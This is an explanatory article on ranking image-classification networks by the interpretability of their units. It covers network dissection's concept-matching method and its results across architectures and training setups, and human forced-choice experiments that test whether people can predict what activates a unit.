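# Ranking vision models by the interpretability of their units: network dissection and human experiments

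## What it means to rank vision models by the interpretability of their units

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image as input and usually outputs a guess at what the image shows. It contains thousands of small internal detectors called units. Some units have a meaning that a person can name, such as dog snouts or the colour red. A unit's interpretability is how well people can make out such a meaning. Researchers also compare whole models by whether one network's units are generally easier to understand than another's. There are two main methods for doing this. One automatically checks units against a list of labelled visual concepts, and the other tests whether people can predict what makes a unit active. The two methods rank the same families of models differently.

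### From an image to an activation map

These models usually classify images. ImageNet, the standard dataset, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and a classifier gives each new image a score for every class. A typical design is VGG, which Simonyan and Zisserman introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) and named after their Oxford research group. Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue. The image passes through a stack of convolutional layers and then three fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. The last layer has 1,000 outputs, one per class.

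A convolutional layer consists of filters, which are small grids of learned weights, three by three in VGG. The network places a filter over one spot, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero (this last step is called the ReLU, or rectified linear unit). The result is the filter's activation at that spot. Repeating this across the whole image, one step at a time, produces a grid of activations called the activation map. Its values are high where the input resembles the filter's pattern and zero or low elsewhere.

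Each filter yields one map, called a channel. Later layers apply their filters to the maps of earlier ones, so they combine simple patterns into complex ones and cover more of the image. Two stacked layers of three-by-three filters span five by five pixels. Pooling steps shrink the maps by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block, while the number of channels grows in later layers. VGG starts with 64 channels of 224 by 224 positions, and its last convolutional layer has 512 channels of 14 by 14.

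A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer, or one neuron of another kind of layer, treated as a single detector. The 2025 paper *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* uses the word more broadly, for any single number that a network computes from its input. For example, in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined the channels of a VGG network trained to sort images into 365 kinds of scene, such as hangars and runways. Its training labels did not include airplanes, but unit 150 of its last convolutional layer activates on them. A threshold on the unit's highest activation separates ImageNet's two airplane classes from its other objects with 85.6 percent balanced accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

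### The models and their training

AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012 and set off the boom in deep networks for vision. It has five convolutional layers, the first with large filters of 11 by 11 pixels. VGG came out two years later and has 16 to 19 layers with small filters. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) presented GoogLeNet, also called Inception V1, the same month as VGG. GoogLeNet has 22 layers and a twelfth of AlexNet's parameters, and it runs filters of several sizes side by side within a layer.

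In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that a plain 34-layer network made more errors than an 18-layer one. They solved this problem with ResNet, which uses shortcuts to add the input of each block of layers to the block's output, so the block only has to learn a correction. The shortcuts reduced the 34-layer network's error from 28.5 to 25.0 percent, and the design kept working up to 152 layers.

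The vision transformer drops convolution almost entirely. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut an image into patches and fed them to a network built for text, as if each patch were a word. Its layers alternate between self-attention, which mixes information from all patches, and small fully connected networks that process each patch separately. Researchers usually take the neurons of those small networks as the units. These units also have a kind of activation map, with one value per patch, in a 14 by 14 grid for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, built ConvNeXt by changing a ResNet step by step towards a transformer's design, with larger filters and fewer activation functions, while keeping the convolutions.

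What a network learns also depends on its training signal. The most common signal is object labels, as in ImageNet, whose classes are mostly objects photographed one at a time. Scene labels name a place, such as a kitchen or a coast. The main scene dataset, Places365, has 1.6 million images in 365 categories. Self-supervised training needs no human labels, because the task comes from the data itself. Early versions trained networks to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or to restore colour to grey photographs. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are recent self-supervised models. CLIP and SigLIP are trained to match images with their captions, often using hundreds of millions of pairs. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) group the DINO models with CLIP and SigLIP as foundation models, meaning large pretrained networks that can be adapted to many tasks, in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*.

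### Why researchers interpret single units

Interpreting individual units resembles early neuroscience, when researchers recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats to find out what each responded to. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) draw this parallel in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They describe the hope that knowing which feature each unit detects could help researchers trace how units combine into circuits, and so explain the network from its parts.

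That hope makes sense only if single units matter to what the network does, which has been disputed. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, a 2018 paper, describes an earlier finding that removing units selective for one class does no more harm to overall accuracy than removing other units. The 2020 experiments on the scene classifier suggest that overall accuracy can hide a unit's importance to a few classes. Bau and colleagues forced chosen units to output zero and measured accuracy class by class. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 percent, and without the top twenty it fell to 53.5 percent, close to guessing. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 percent.

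The structure of the network also gives a reason to look at units. A layer's activations at one position can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A feature of the input, such as "snow", could in principle correspond to any direction in that space, but the ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes features more likely to line up with the axes during training. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such axes a privileged basis and add that it encourages this alignment but does not guarantee it.

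### Superposition

The main obstacle to aligning features with units is that a network may have more features to represent than it has units, in which case not every feature can have its own unit. In superposition, features share units. Each feature has its own direction, but few of these directions lie along an axis. If feature *i* is present with strength *x*ᵢ and has direction *W*ᵢ, the layer's activations are the sum *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …, and a single unit's activation is one coordinate of that sum.

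Elhage and colleagues used very small networks to show when this happens. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. It kept all five when each was absent from 90 percent of inputs, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is present alone produces a false signal of about 0.31 of its strength for each neighbour. The false signal for the other two features is negative, and the ReLU removes it. This interference does little damage as long as features rarely occur together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, a 2026 paper, states the condition as having far fewer features active at once than neurons, and far fewer neurons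 than features in total.

The damage is much greater for anyone trying to interpret individual units. In the pentagon, each of the two axes represents part of at least four of the five features, so neither axis has a single meaning. Researchers call such units polysemantic. Real networks contain many units that respond to unrelated things, as superposition would produce, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks.

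Superposition was one reason Zimmermann and colleagues expected interpretability to improve with model size, since a larger model has more units and could give each feature its own. But if some architectures store more features per unit than others, a test of single units will give them lower scores because of how they store features, even when a person could easily understand the features themselves.

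### Interpreting learned directions instead

The choice to interpret units one by one is a choice of the neuron basis. The alternative is a dictionary basis: a set of directions learned from the layer's activations and interpreted in place of the units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, used a method called non-negative matrix factorization. They ran many images through a network and collected the activations of one layer in a table *A*, with a row per image and a column per unit. The method then looks for two smaller tables, neither with negative entries, whose product comes as close to *A* as possible:

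*A* ≈ *Z D*ᵀ

Each column of *D* is a dictionary element, which mixes the units in fixed proportions. Each row of *Z* gives the amount of each element for one image. An element might combine a lot of one unit with a little of two others. This mixture is meant to isolate a pattern, such as striped fur, that none of the three units isolates alone.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that does a similar job. It learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few for any one input. The set can be several times larger than the number of units, as superposition requires. With either method, researchers have to choose how many directions to learn, and sparse autoencoders are especially sensitive to their training settings. Units, by contrast, are already part of the network, so two researchers who study the same layer will study the same units.

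### How unit scores become a ranking of models

Researchers rank models by scoring individual units or directions within each model, rather than by measuring the interpretability of the whole model directly. They have to decide which units or directions to sample, how to score each one, and how to combine the scores into a single figure.

The choice of units determines what a ranking measures. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared architectures on every unit of the last convolutional layer, because detectors for objects and other high-level concepts are most common there. Zimmermann and colleagues drew 84 units per model, each time picking a layer at random from the whole network and then a unit within it, so that late layers, which have more units, would not dominate. The 2026 study of foundation models used only the learned directions in each model's final representation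 that contributed most to its predictions on a fixed set of images. Models with the same name can also differ between studies, as the ResNet in the 2017 comparison has 152 layers and the standard one in the 2023 experiments has 50.

The score for a single unit can be the overlap between its active regions and a labelled concept, the share of people who pick the right image in a test, or how accurately people point to where a feature is active. A unit can score well on one of these measures and badly on another.

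The last step, combining the results for individual units into one score per model, can reverse a ranking by itself. If one layer has 500 units that match 100 different concepts and another has 2,000 units that match 200, the larger layer ranks higher by number of concepts and the smaller one by concepts per unit. Real layers can differ in width even more than this, from 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 2,048 at the end of ResNet-152. Bau and colleagues (2017) counted distinct concepts, so a second airplane detector doesn't raise the score and a unit that nobody can make sense of doesn't lower it. Zimmermann and colleagues averaged over units, so the second detector adds to the score and the unintelligible unit reduces it.

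### Two rankings and two meanings of "interpretable"

In 2017 Bau and colleagues counted the concepts matched by each network's units and ranked ResNet first, VGG second, GoogLeNet third and AlexNet last. In 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues used human participants to test nine models, including ResNets, a ConvNeXt and vision transformers, and found none more interpretable than GoogLeNet.

The two results use different definitions of "interpretable". *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the 2017 work, defines interpretability as the degree of alignment with human-interpretable concepts, which in practice are the entries on a fixed list. For Zimmermann and colleagues, a unit is interpretable if a person who has seen examples of what activates it can predict its response to new images. This definition doesn't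 require a list of concepts, and the person need not be able to put the pattern into words.

A unit can pass either test and fail the other. The 2017 list covers colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes, but has no category for plain shapes. A unit that detects left-facing curves could therefore go unmatched, though a person might recognize the pattern from a few pictures. Bau and colleagues also show a GoogLeNet unit that is active on both horses and dogs. Their method gives each unit only its best-matching label, so anyone who used the name of one animal to predict when this unit is active would be wrong about the other.

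## Counting units that match labelled concepts: network dissection

Network dissection scores a unit by how well its active regions pick out one kind of thing in images, such as dogs or the colour red. Earlier studies had shown people the images that activated a unit most and asked them what the images had in common. Zhou and colleagues point out that this takes too much human work for networks as large as ResNet. Bau and colleagues therefore automated the process in 2017, using a large set of images with most of their pixels already labelled.

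### The labelled images

This image set is Broden, short for "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset". It combines five existing collections: ADE, OpenSurfaces, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part and the Describable Textures Dataset. In the slides for their 2017 talk, Bau and colleagues put its size at 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. The concepts fall into six categories:

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | Example |
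|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 584 | 491 | car |
| Scene | 468 | 38 | airport terminal |
| Part | 234 | 854 | wheel |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | striped |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | food |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | red |

The category figures add up to 1,376 rather than 1,197, probably because some words belong to two categories. "Skyscraper", for example, is both an object and a scene.

Bau and colleagues merged synonyms from the five collections, so that each concept corresponds to one English word, and ignored positional words such as "left" and "top". They kept only concepts with at least ten images. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel originally labelled "left front cat leg" counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Texture and scene labels apply to a whole image. Software gave every pixel one of eleven colour names.

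### Scoring a unit

The scoring needs no extra training, and it works the same way for every unit of a convolutional layer:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image, filling in the values between the original grid points by interpolation. The pixels at or above the threshold form the unit's mask.
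4. Compare the mask with the labelled pixels of each concept and compute their intersection over union (IoU).
5. Take the concept with the highest IoU as the unit's label. If this IoU exceeds 0.04, the unit is a concept detector.
6. Count the different concepts that the layer's detectors match. This number of unique detectors is the layer's score.

For a unit *k* and a concept *c*, let *M*ₖ(*x*) be the unit's mask on image *x*, and *L*_c(*x*) the pixels of that image with the concept's label. The score is

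IoU = Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∩ *L*_c(*x*)| / Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∪ *L*_c(*x*)|

where the vertical bars mean the number of pixels and both sums run over images. The division comes after the sums, so a unit can't earn a high score from a close match on one image. The sums include only images that have at least one label from the concept's category. Photographs from the texture collection, for instance, may contain objects that nobody labelled, and including them would penalize an object detector for correct responses.

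As an invented example, suppose the images with object labels contain 10 million pixels in total, and a unit's mask covers 50,000 of them, or 0.5 percent. The unit is mostly active on dogs, but also on some other animals:

| Concept | Labelled pixels | Overlap with the mask | Pixels covered by either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 100,000 | 15,000 | 135,000 | 0.111 |
| Horse | 80,000 | 8,000 | 122,000 | 0.066 |
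| Cat | 60,000 | 3,000 | 107,000 | 0.028 |

Dogs and horses both pass the cut-off, but the unit gets only the label "dog", its best match. If 20 other units in the layer also match "dog" best, the layer has 21 concept detectors but only one unique detector.

Each unit has its own threshold, so a unit with weak activations still gets a mask of about the same size as any other. The choice to keep the top 0.5 percent of activations affects which labels units receive. Zhou and colleagues varied this share between 0.25 and 4 percent on AlexNet, and found that the method missed some objects at smaller shares and matched more units to general concepts, such as colours and textures, at larger ones. In one of their examples, a unit that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses both best match the colour brown at a loose threshold, and only their highest activations distinguish them.

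### What an IoU of 0.04 requires

An IoU of 0.04 is a low threshold. If the mask and the concept cover equal areas, and a share *p* of each overlaps with the other, the IoU is *p*/(2 − *p*), which reaches 0.04 when *p* is about 7.7 percent. A unit can therefore count as a detector even when more than nine tenths of its active area lies outside the concept.

Even the best matches are far from complete. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), which criticizes the method, notes that the best example units in the original paper reach an IoU of only about 30 percent. Bau and colleagues list the highest of these, a ResNet unit that matches trains, at 0.293.

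Part of the reason is the fixed size of the mask. If a mask covers 0.5 percent of the pixels and a concept covers 2 percent, their IoU can be at most 0.25, even when the mask lies entirely inside the concept. A unit can also have a modest score and still be a good indicator of whether the concept is present. VGG's unit 150 tells airplanes from other objects fairly reliably, but Bau and colleagues, using the updated 2020 method, measured its IoU with airplanes at just 0.09.

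A unit active on 0.5 percent of positions can't reach an IoU of 0.04 for a concept that covers more than 12.5 percent of the pixels (0.5/12.5 = 0.04) or less than 0.02 percent (0.02/0.5 = 0.04). These limits are approximate because the IoU is computed only over images with labels from the concept's category, where a unit may be active on more or less than 0.5 percent of the pixels.

The upper limit matters most for colours, because every pixel has a colour. Each of the eleven colours covers 9.1 percent of the pixels on average, so the highest possible IoU for an average colour is about 0.055. A colour that fills much more than an eighth of Broden cannot have any detectors. This may be why Bau and colleagues found detectors for many objects and textures in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, but for only one colour.

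A different IoU cut-off would change the number of detectors in every network, but Bau and colleagues report that the order of the networks stays the same.

### The ranking of architectures

The 2017 comparison covered AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152, each trained from scratch on object labels and on scene labels. ResNet had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. For the extended journal version, Zhou and colleagues added DenseNet-161, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in the same block. It ranked between ResNet and VGG. This order holds generally but not for every training set. Among the networks trained on ImageNet, GoogLeNet had more unique detectors than VGG.

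The main papers show these totals as bar charts. Exact counts for objects, the largest of the six categories, come from Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a workshop paper of 2017:

| Network | Training data | Units that detect an object | Different objects detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
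| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |

ResNet's lead is much larger in detectors than in unique detectors. On ImageNet it has more than 17 times as many object detectors as AlexNet, but they cover fewer than four times as many objects, because an average of about eleven ResNet units detect each object. The 2023 critique describes the share of ResNet units with an IoU above 0.04 as small. This contradicts the workshop paper's counts, in which object detectors alone make up 858 of the layer's 2,048 units, or 42 percent.

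Bau and colleagues suggest that depth explains the ranking, writing that deeper architectures "appear to allow greater interpretability". Comparing layers within each network gives some support for this. In AlexNet, most concepts in the first two layers are colours and textures, while objects and parts become common in the fifth. Zhou and colleagues found more object and scene detectors in the later layers of every architecture they examined. They reason that later layers can represent more visually complex things because they build on the patterns of earlier ones.

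Depth does not explain the whole order. GoogLeNet ranks below VGG even though it has 22 layers and VGG has 16. DenseNet-161 also ranks below ResNet-152, which is shallower. The architectures differ in many other ways, including the number of units in the last layer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the count may favour large networks, and when they divided the count by the number of units, VGG came first.

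A higher count also doesn't mean closer matches, because once a unit's IoU passes 0.04, a better match adds nothing to the layer's score. Bau and colleagues published the best-matching units for five concepts in three networks trained on Places365. VGG's best unit for houses has an IoU of 0.070, compared with 0.137 in GoogLeNet and 0.142 in ResNet. For plants, the figures are 0.086, 0.139 and 0.126. VGG is also behind GoogLeNet on trains and airplanes, and the two are nearly equal on dogs. Five concepts are a small sample, but they show that VGG can rank above GoogLeNet even where its individual detectors match less well.

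### Training data and training task

Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks with the same architecture trained on objects. Places365 produced the most, followed by Places205, which has fewer scene categories but more images, and then ImageNet. Bau and colleagues suggest that training on scenes produces more because a scene consists of many objects, so a network that has to recognize kitchens benefits from detecting stoves and cupboards. In the workshop counts, switching from ImageNet to Places nearly doubles the number of different objects detected by AlexNet, from 21 to 40. For ResNet, the number of different objects rises by only nine, while the number of object detectors falls by 84.

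The training data also influence which objects the units detect. Zhou and colleagues report in their workshop paper that dog detectors are the most common kind in both networks trained on ImageNet, whose classes include more than a hundred dog breeds. In the networks trained on Places, the most common kind is water detectors for AlexNet and airplane detectors for ResNet.

Bau and colleagues also tested ten self-supervised networks, all with AlexNet's architecture or one derived from it. Besides jigsaw puzzles and colouring, the training tasks included putting video frames in order and predicting the sound that goes with a picture. None of these networks was nearly as interpretable as those trained on human labels. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors.

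Their laboratory at MIT put detailed results for individual networks online, on pages titled with the counts. The page for the network trained on sound is MIT CSAIL's *48/256 units covering 21 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. The pages for two networks that learned from the movement of a camera are *60/256 units covering 16 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* and *37/256 units covering 13 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. An AlexNet trained on Places205 labels had units matching 64 concepts. Much of the difference arises because several units match the same concept. In the last of these self-supervised networks, at least nine of the 37 detectors match the texture "veined".

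The network that learned to colour greyscale images formed almost no colour detectors. Bau and colleagues propose that, in general, units come to represent the concepts a network needs for its task. A network can track a moving patch or colour a photograph by recognizing textures, so it has little need for object detectors. The network trained on sound also fits this explanation, because it did form some detectors for people and cars, which make characteristic noises.

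Zhou and colleagues later added a network that learned from captions. They trained an 18-layer ResNet, together with a text generator, on photographs with five written descriptions each. Many object detectors emerged, although the training included no list of object classes. They conclude that ordinary sentences contain enough information about objects to produce such units.

The self-supervised networks in these comparisons are from 2015 to 2017 and have little in common with DINOv2 or DINOv3. Their low counts apply to the early training tasks they used and to an AlexNet-sized network, not to self-supervised training in general.

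### Training conditions

To measure how much training conditions affect interpretability when architecture and data are the same, Bau and colleagues used an AlexNet trained on Places205 as their baseline and changed one condition at a time.

Three repeats of training with different random starting weights reached nearly the same accuracy, 50.0 percent, and produced similar numbers of detectors and unique detectors. Chance variation in training is therefore unlikely to explain large gaps between architectures, although the repeats covered only AlexNet.

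Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Without dropout, the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, and its accuracy was 49.2 percent.

Batch normalization had the largest effect. This technique speeds up training by rescaling each unit's activations to a standard average and spread over a batch of images. It raised accuracy slightly, to 50.5 percent, but significantly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for features to drift away from the axes of single units during training. In a separate experiment, they rotated a layer's axes at random, and the number of unique detectors fell by 80 percent while the network's predictions stayed the same. They didn't test whether batch normalization causes such a rotation. Batch normalization can't be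 decisive for the ranking of architectures, since ResNet applies it after every convolution and still comes first.

Training length matters mostly at the start. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, which is roughly one pass through Places205. MIT CSAIL's page for the network at step 12,164 is titled *88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. The title is *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* around step 1.2 million and *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* around step 2.4 million. After the early stage, the number of detectors grew by only 14, while the number of different concepts more than doubled. Neither number grew in the second half of the run.

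Some units kept their concept and matched it better over time. The IoU of unit 246 with heads, for example, rose from 0.04 to 0.08. Others switched concepts, such as unit 9, which matched water at first and pool tables later. Zhou and colleagues describe two units that detected roads before one became a car detector and the other an airplane detector.

They also tested how units change when a trained network learns a new task, by continuing to train an ImageNet AlexNet on Places365 and a Places365 AlexNet on ImageNet. In each case, a little over half of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer kept their concept (139 and 135 units). In the switch from ImageNet to Places365, a unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls, and two other dog units came to detect horses and cows. Of the 117 units that changed in that switch, all but eight kept some visual similarity to their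 old concept, most often in shape or texture.

### Wider layers and accuracy on a new task

To test whether a layer with more units separates more concepts, Bau and colleagues tripled AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units. They also removed the fully connected layers after it, so the network predicted the scene directly from the average of each unit's activation map. The new network was about half a percentage point less accurate than the standard one on Places365, but it had many more detectors and unique detectors. Because the experiment changed both the width and the later layers, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from width.

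Increasing the number of units further, to 1,024 and 2,048, did not add significantly more unique detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that only a limited number of concepts may help with recognizing scenes. Zhou and colleagues also widened the network's middle layers. This version had more unique detectors in those layers too, and was about half a percentage point more accurate than the standard AlexNet.

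The number of detectors is also somewhat related to how useful a network's features are for other tasks. Bau and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of each network's last convolutional layer to recognize human actions in the action40 dataset. Networks with more unique object detectors tended to have higher accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency on three other datasets, two with scenes and one with objects.

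This correlation is limited evidence because the networks form two clusters. Supervised networks have more object detectors and higher accuracy than self-supervised ones. This difference could produce a positive correlation even if the number of detectors had no effect on accuracy. The most accurate network on action40 was the ResNet trained on ImageNet, which has fewer unique object detectors than the ResNet trained on Places365. Bau and colleagues think that it also matters whether the detected concepts suit the new task. Because batch normalization raised accuracy but lowered the detector count, they do not regard interpretability as a by-product of accuracy.

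### Concepts that the method misses

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit scores badly if its concept is not in Broden, even if people understand it easily. Zhou and colleagues give the example of the corner of a room, which is missing because it is hard to name. A unit can also be too specific for Broden's labels. For example, a unit that detects only the legs of wooden stools covers so little of the area labelled "chair" that its IoU may stay below 0.04.

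Other omissions come from scoring units one at a time. If several units represent a concept jointly, none of them may match it well enough alone. A small error also arises when a unit's strongest response is slightly off the centre of the image region it covers, because this shifts the enlarged activation map by a few pixels and reduces the overlap.

All of these problems lower the scores of units that people might understand. But a unit can also pass the low cut-off without reliably indicating its concept. The count of unique detectors in a layer may therefore be higher or lower than the number of understandable units.

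### The 2020 update

Bau and colleagues published a revised method in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2020. The main change was to replace Broden's fixed labels with a segmentation model, a separate neural network that marks the concepts in any image.

| | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | mostly people | segmentation model |
| Images | Broden | held-out photographs not used in training |
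| Concepts | 1,197 in six categories | 1,825 objects, parts, materials and colours |
| Share of positions above the threshold | 0.5 percent | 1 percent |
| IoU cut-off | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Most of the 1,825 concepts are parts, because the new list adds the top, bottom, left and right halves of every object as separate concepts. The list no longer includes textures and scenes.

Automatic labels let researchers score a network on the kind of images it was built for without first having people label them. But the segmentation model that produces the labels makes mistakes. Its mean IoU is 23.4 percent for objects, 28.8 percent for parts and 54.2 percent for materials. A unit may therefore score low because it matches the concept poorly or because the segmentation model marked the concept in the wrong place.

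The larger mask also changes which concepts a unit can match. With 1 percent of positions active, a unit can match concepts that cover between about 0.04 and 25 percent of the pixels, compared with 0.02 to 12.5 percent before. The highest IoU possible for an average colour rises from 0.055 to about 0.11. The units in the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained VGG-16 matched eight of the eleven colours, along with 51 objects, 22 parts and 12 materials. These counts can't be compared with those from 2017 because the concepts, images and threshold all differ.

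One objection to the original method in the 2023 critique is that a unit's match with a concept does not show that the unit plays that role in the network's predictions. Bau and colleagues had already tested this in the 2020 study by removing units, as in the ski resort experiment, for all 365 scene classes. Removing the 20 most important of the 512 units for a class reduced the accuracy for that class to 53.0 percent on average, where guessing gives 50 percent. Removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points. Units that were among the most important for many classes also tended to have a higher IoU with their concepts.

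The researchers used the same approach on networks that generate images, where a unit's activation helps produce the picture. In a network that generated pictures of churches, they switched off the 20 units that best matched trees. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3 percent, and the network filled the gaps with the walls and windows that the trees would have hidden.

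## Human forced-choice experiments on units

In a forced-choice task, a person sees examples of what activates a unit, then picks which of two new images activates it more strongly. The share of correct answers is the unit's human interpretability score, and guessing gives 0.5. The task tests whether people can work out from examples what a unit detects. Network dissection doesn't test this, because it uses people only to label images beforehand. Researchers in Tübingen developed the task to compare different kinds of examples within one network, and only later used it to compare networks.

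### The task and its first results

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task to find out how much feature visualizations help people. A feature visualization is a synthetic image made by starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Photographs rarely show one feature alone. In an example from Zimmermann and colleagues, the photographs that most activate a feather detector would probably show birds, including their beaks and claws, and blue sky. Synthetic images are meant to avoid this problem by containing only what activates the unit. Without extra constraints these images look noisy, but critics suspect that the constraints make them less faithful to the network.

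A trial has four steps:

1. The participant sees nine reference images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it very weakly.
2. Between the two groups are two query images. Both are photographs, one from the top of the unit's range of activations and one from the bottom.
3. The participant picks the query image that they think activates the unit strongly, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.
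4. The screen shows which answer was right.

Suppose the strong reference images all contain stripes and the weak ones show plain surfaces. If one query image is a zebra and the other a calm lake, the zebra is the better choice. The participant doesn't need to know anything about neural networks. A unit's activation for a whole image is the average over its activation map.

Borowski and colleagues tested units from many layers of GoogLeNet. The query images were always photographs, while the reference images were either photographs or feature visualizations. They ran one experiment with 10 participants and another with 23:

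| Reference images | Correct with photographs | Correct with feature visualizations |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 91% | 72% |
| One strong, second experiment | 73% | 64% |

Without reference images, participants answered correctly close to 50 percent of the time. Feature visualizations therefore help, but ordinary photographs help more, and participants who saw photographs gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage when the query images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images, and that supporters of feature visualization had claimed it was more precise.

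People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than lay participants, so later, larger studies could recruit online. Units that looked especially interpretable in earlier publications were not significantly easier to understand than randomly chosen ones, which suggests that larger studies could also sample units at random.

The easiest units seemed to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects, and the hardest had very varied reference images. But the researchers were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image", and could not explain how they did it. A correct choice is evidence that a person can predict the unit's response, but it doesn't show what they based the prediction on. In the zebra example, a participant might reject the lake because it looks like the weak reference images, without noticing the stripes. Colin and colleagues found in 2026 that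 people can score above 50 percent even when the strong reference images carry almost no information.

Borowski and colleagues designed the task to get the best possible performance from participants, using the most extreme images as queries. The scores are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a measure of how well people understand a unit's typical behaviour.

### Predicting the effect of hiding part of an image

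A unit that is active on photographs of dogs could be responding to the eyes or to the whole face. The two nearly always appear together, so a person could pass the original task without knowing which one matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues therefore tested whether people can predict how a unit's activation changes when a square covers part of the image (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, 2021).

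Researchers selected photographs that strongly activate a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies of each. They placed a 90 by 90 pixel square where it reduced the unit's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate the unit, then picked the copy they thought had the higher activation. Each of the five conditions had fifty online participants, and the conditions differed only in the reference images.

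Participants were right 60 percent of the time without reference images and 67 percent of the time with feature visualizations. Accuracy was between 66 and 67 percent with photographs, a mixture of photographs and feature visualizations, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Accuracy did not differ significantly between these four kinds of reference images.

Two simple rules did almost as well, each scoring 63 percent: always choosing the copy that leaves the main object more visible, and always choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied region. Reference images therefore added only about four points to what a person could score by guessing that units respond to prominent things. Lack of effort can't explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

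Some of the difficulty is built into the task. In some trials the two copies differed little in activation, and accuracy tended to be higher when the gap was larger. A square of fixed size may also cover the relevant part of the image poorly. Even so, accuracy was well below the 92 percent in the original task. People can often recognize the kind of image that activates a unit without knowing which part of the image is responsible.

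Later researchers have kept using this version of the task. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment that used it to compare newer feature visualizations on the output units of a VGG-16, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. It also suggests a parallel study with learned directions instead of individual neurons.

### Nine models and four design choices

In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the original task to compare whole models. Superposition was one reason they expected larger models to be more interpretable. Another was that models trained on larger datasets make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features that people also use.

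Zimmermann and colleagues chose nine models that vary in four ways:

| Design choice | Models compared |
|---|---|
| Size | From GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million |
| Architecture | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 for width and depth; ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B for the type of layer |
| Training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B, trained on about 1 million ImageNet images, against CLIP versions of both, trained on 400 million images |
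| Robustness | ResNet-50 against a version trained to resist adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations to an image that fool a network |

WideResNet-50 is a ResNet with more channels per layer, and ViT-B is a medium-sized vision transformer.

Only the last row, which compares two ResNet-50s, isolates a single factor. The CLIP models differ from their counterparts in both training task and amount of data, and ConvNeXt-B is larger than GoogLeNet, eight years newer and different in design. These confounds would make large differences in score hard to explain. They matter less here because all nine models scored about the same, although opposite effects could still cancel out.

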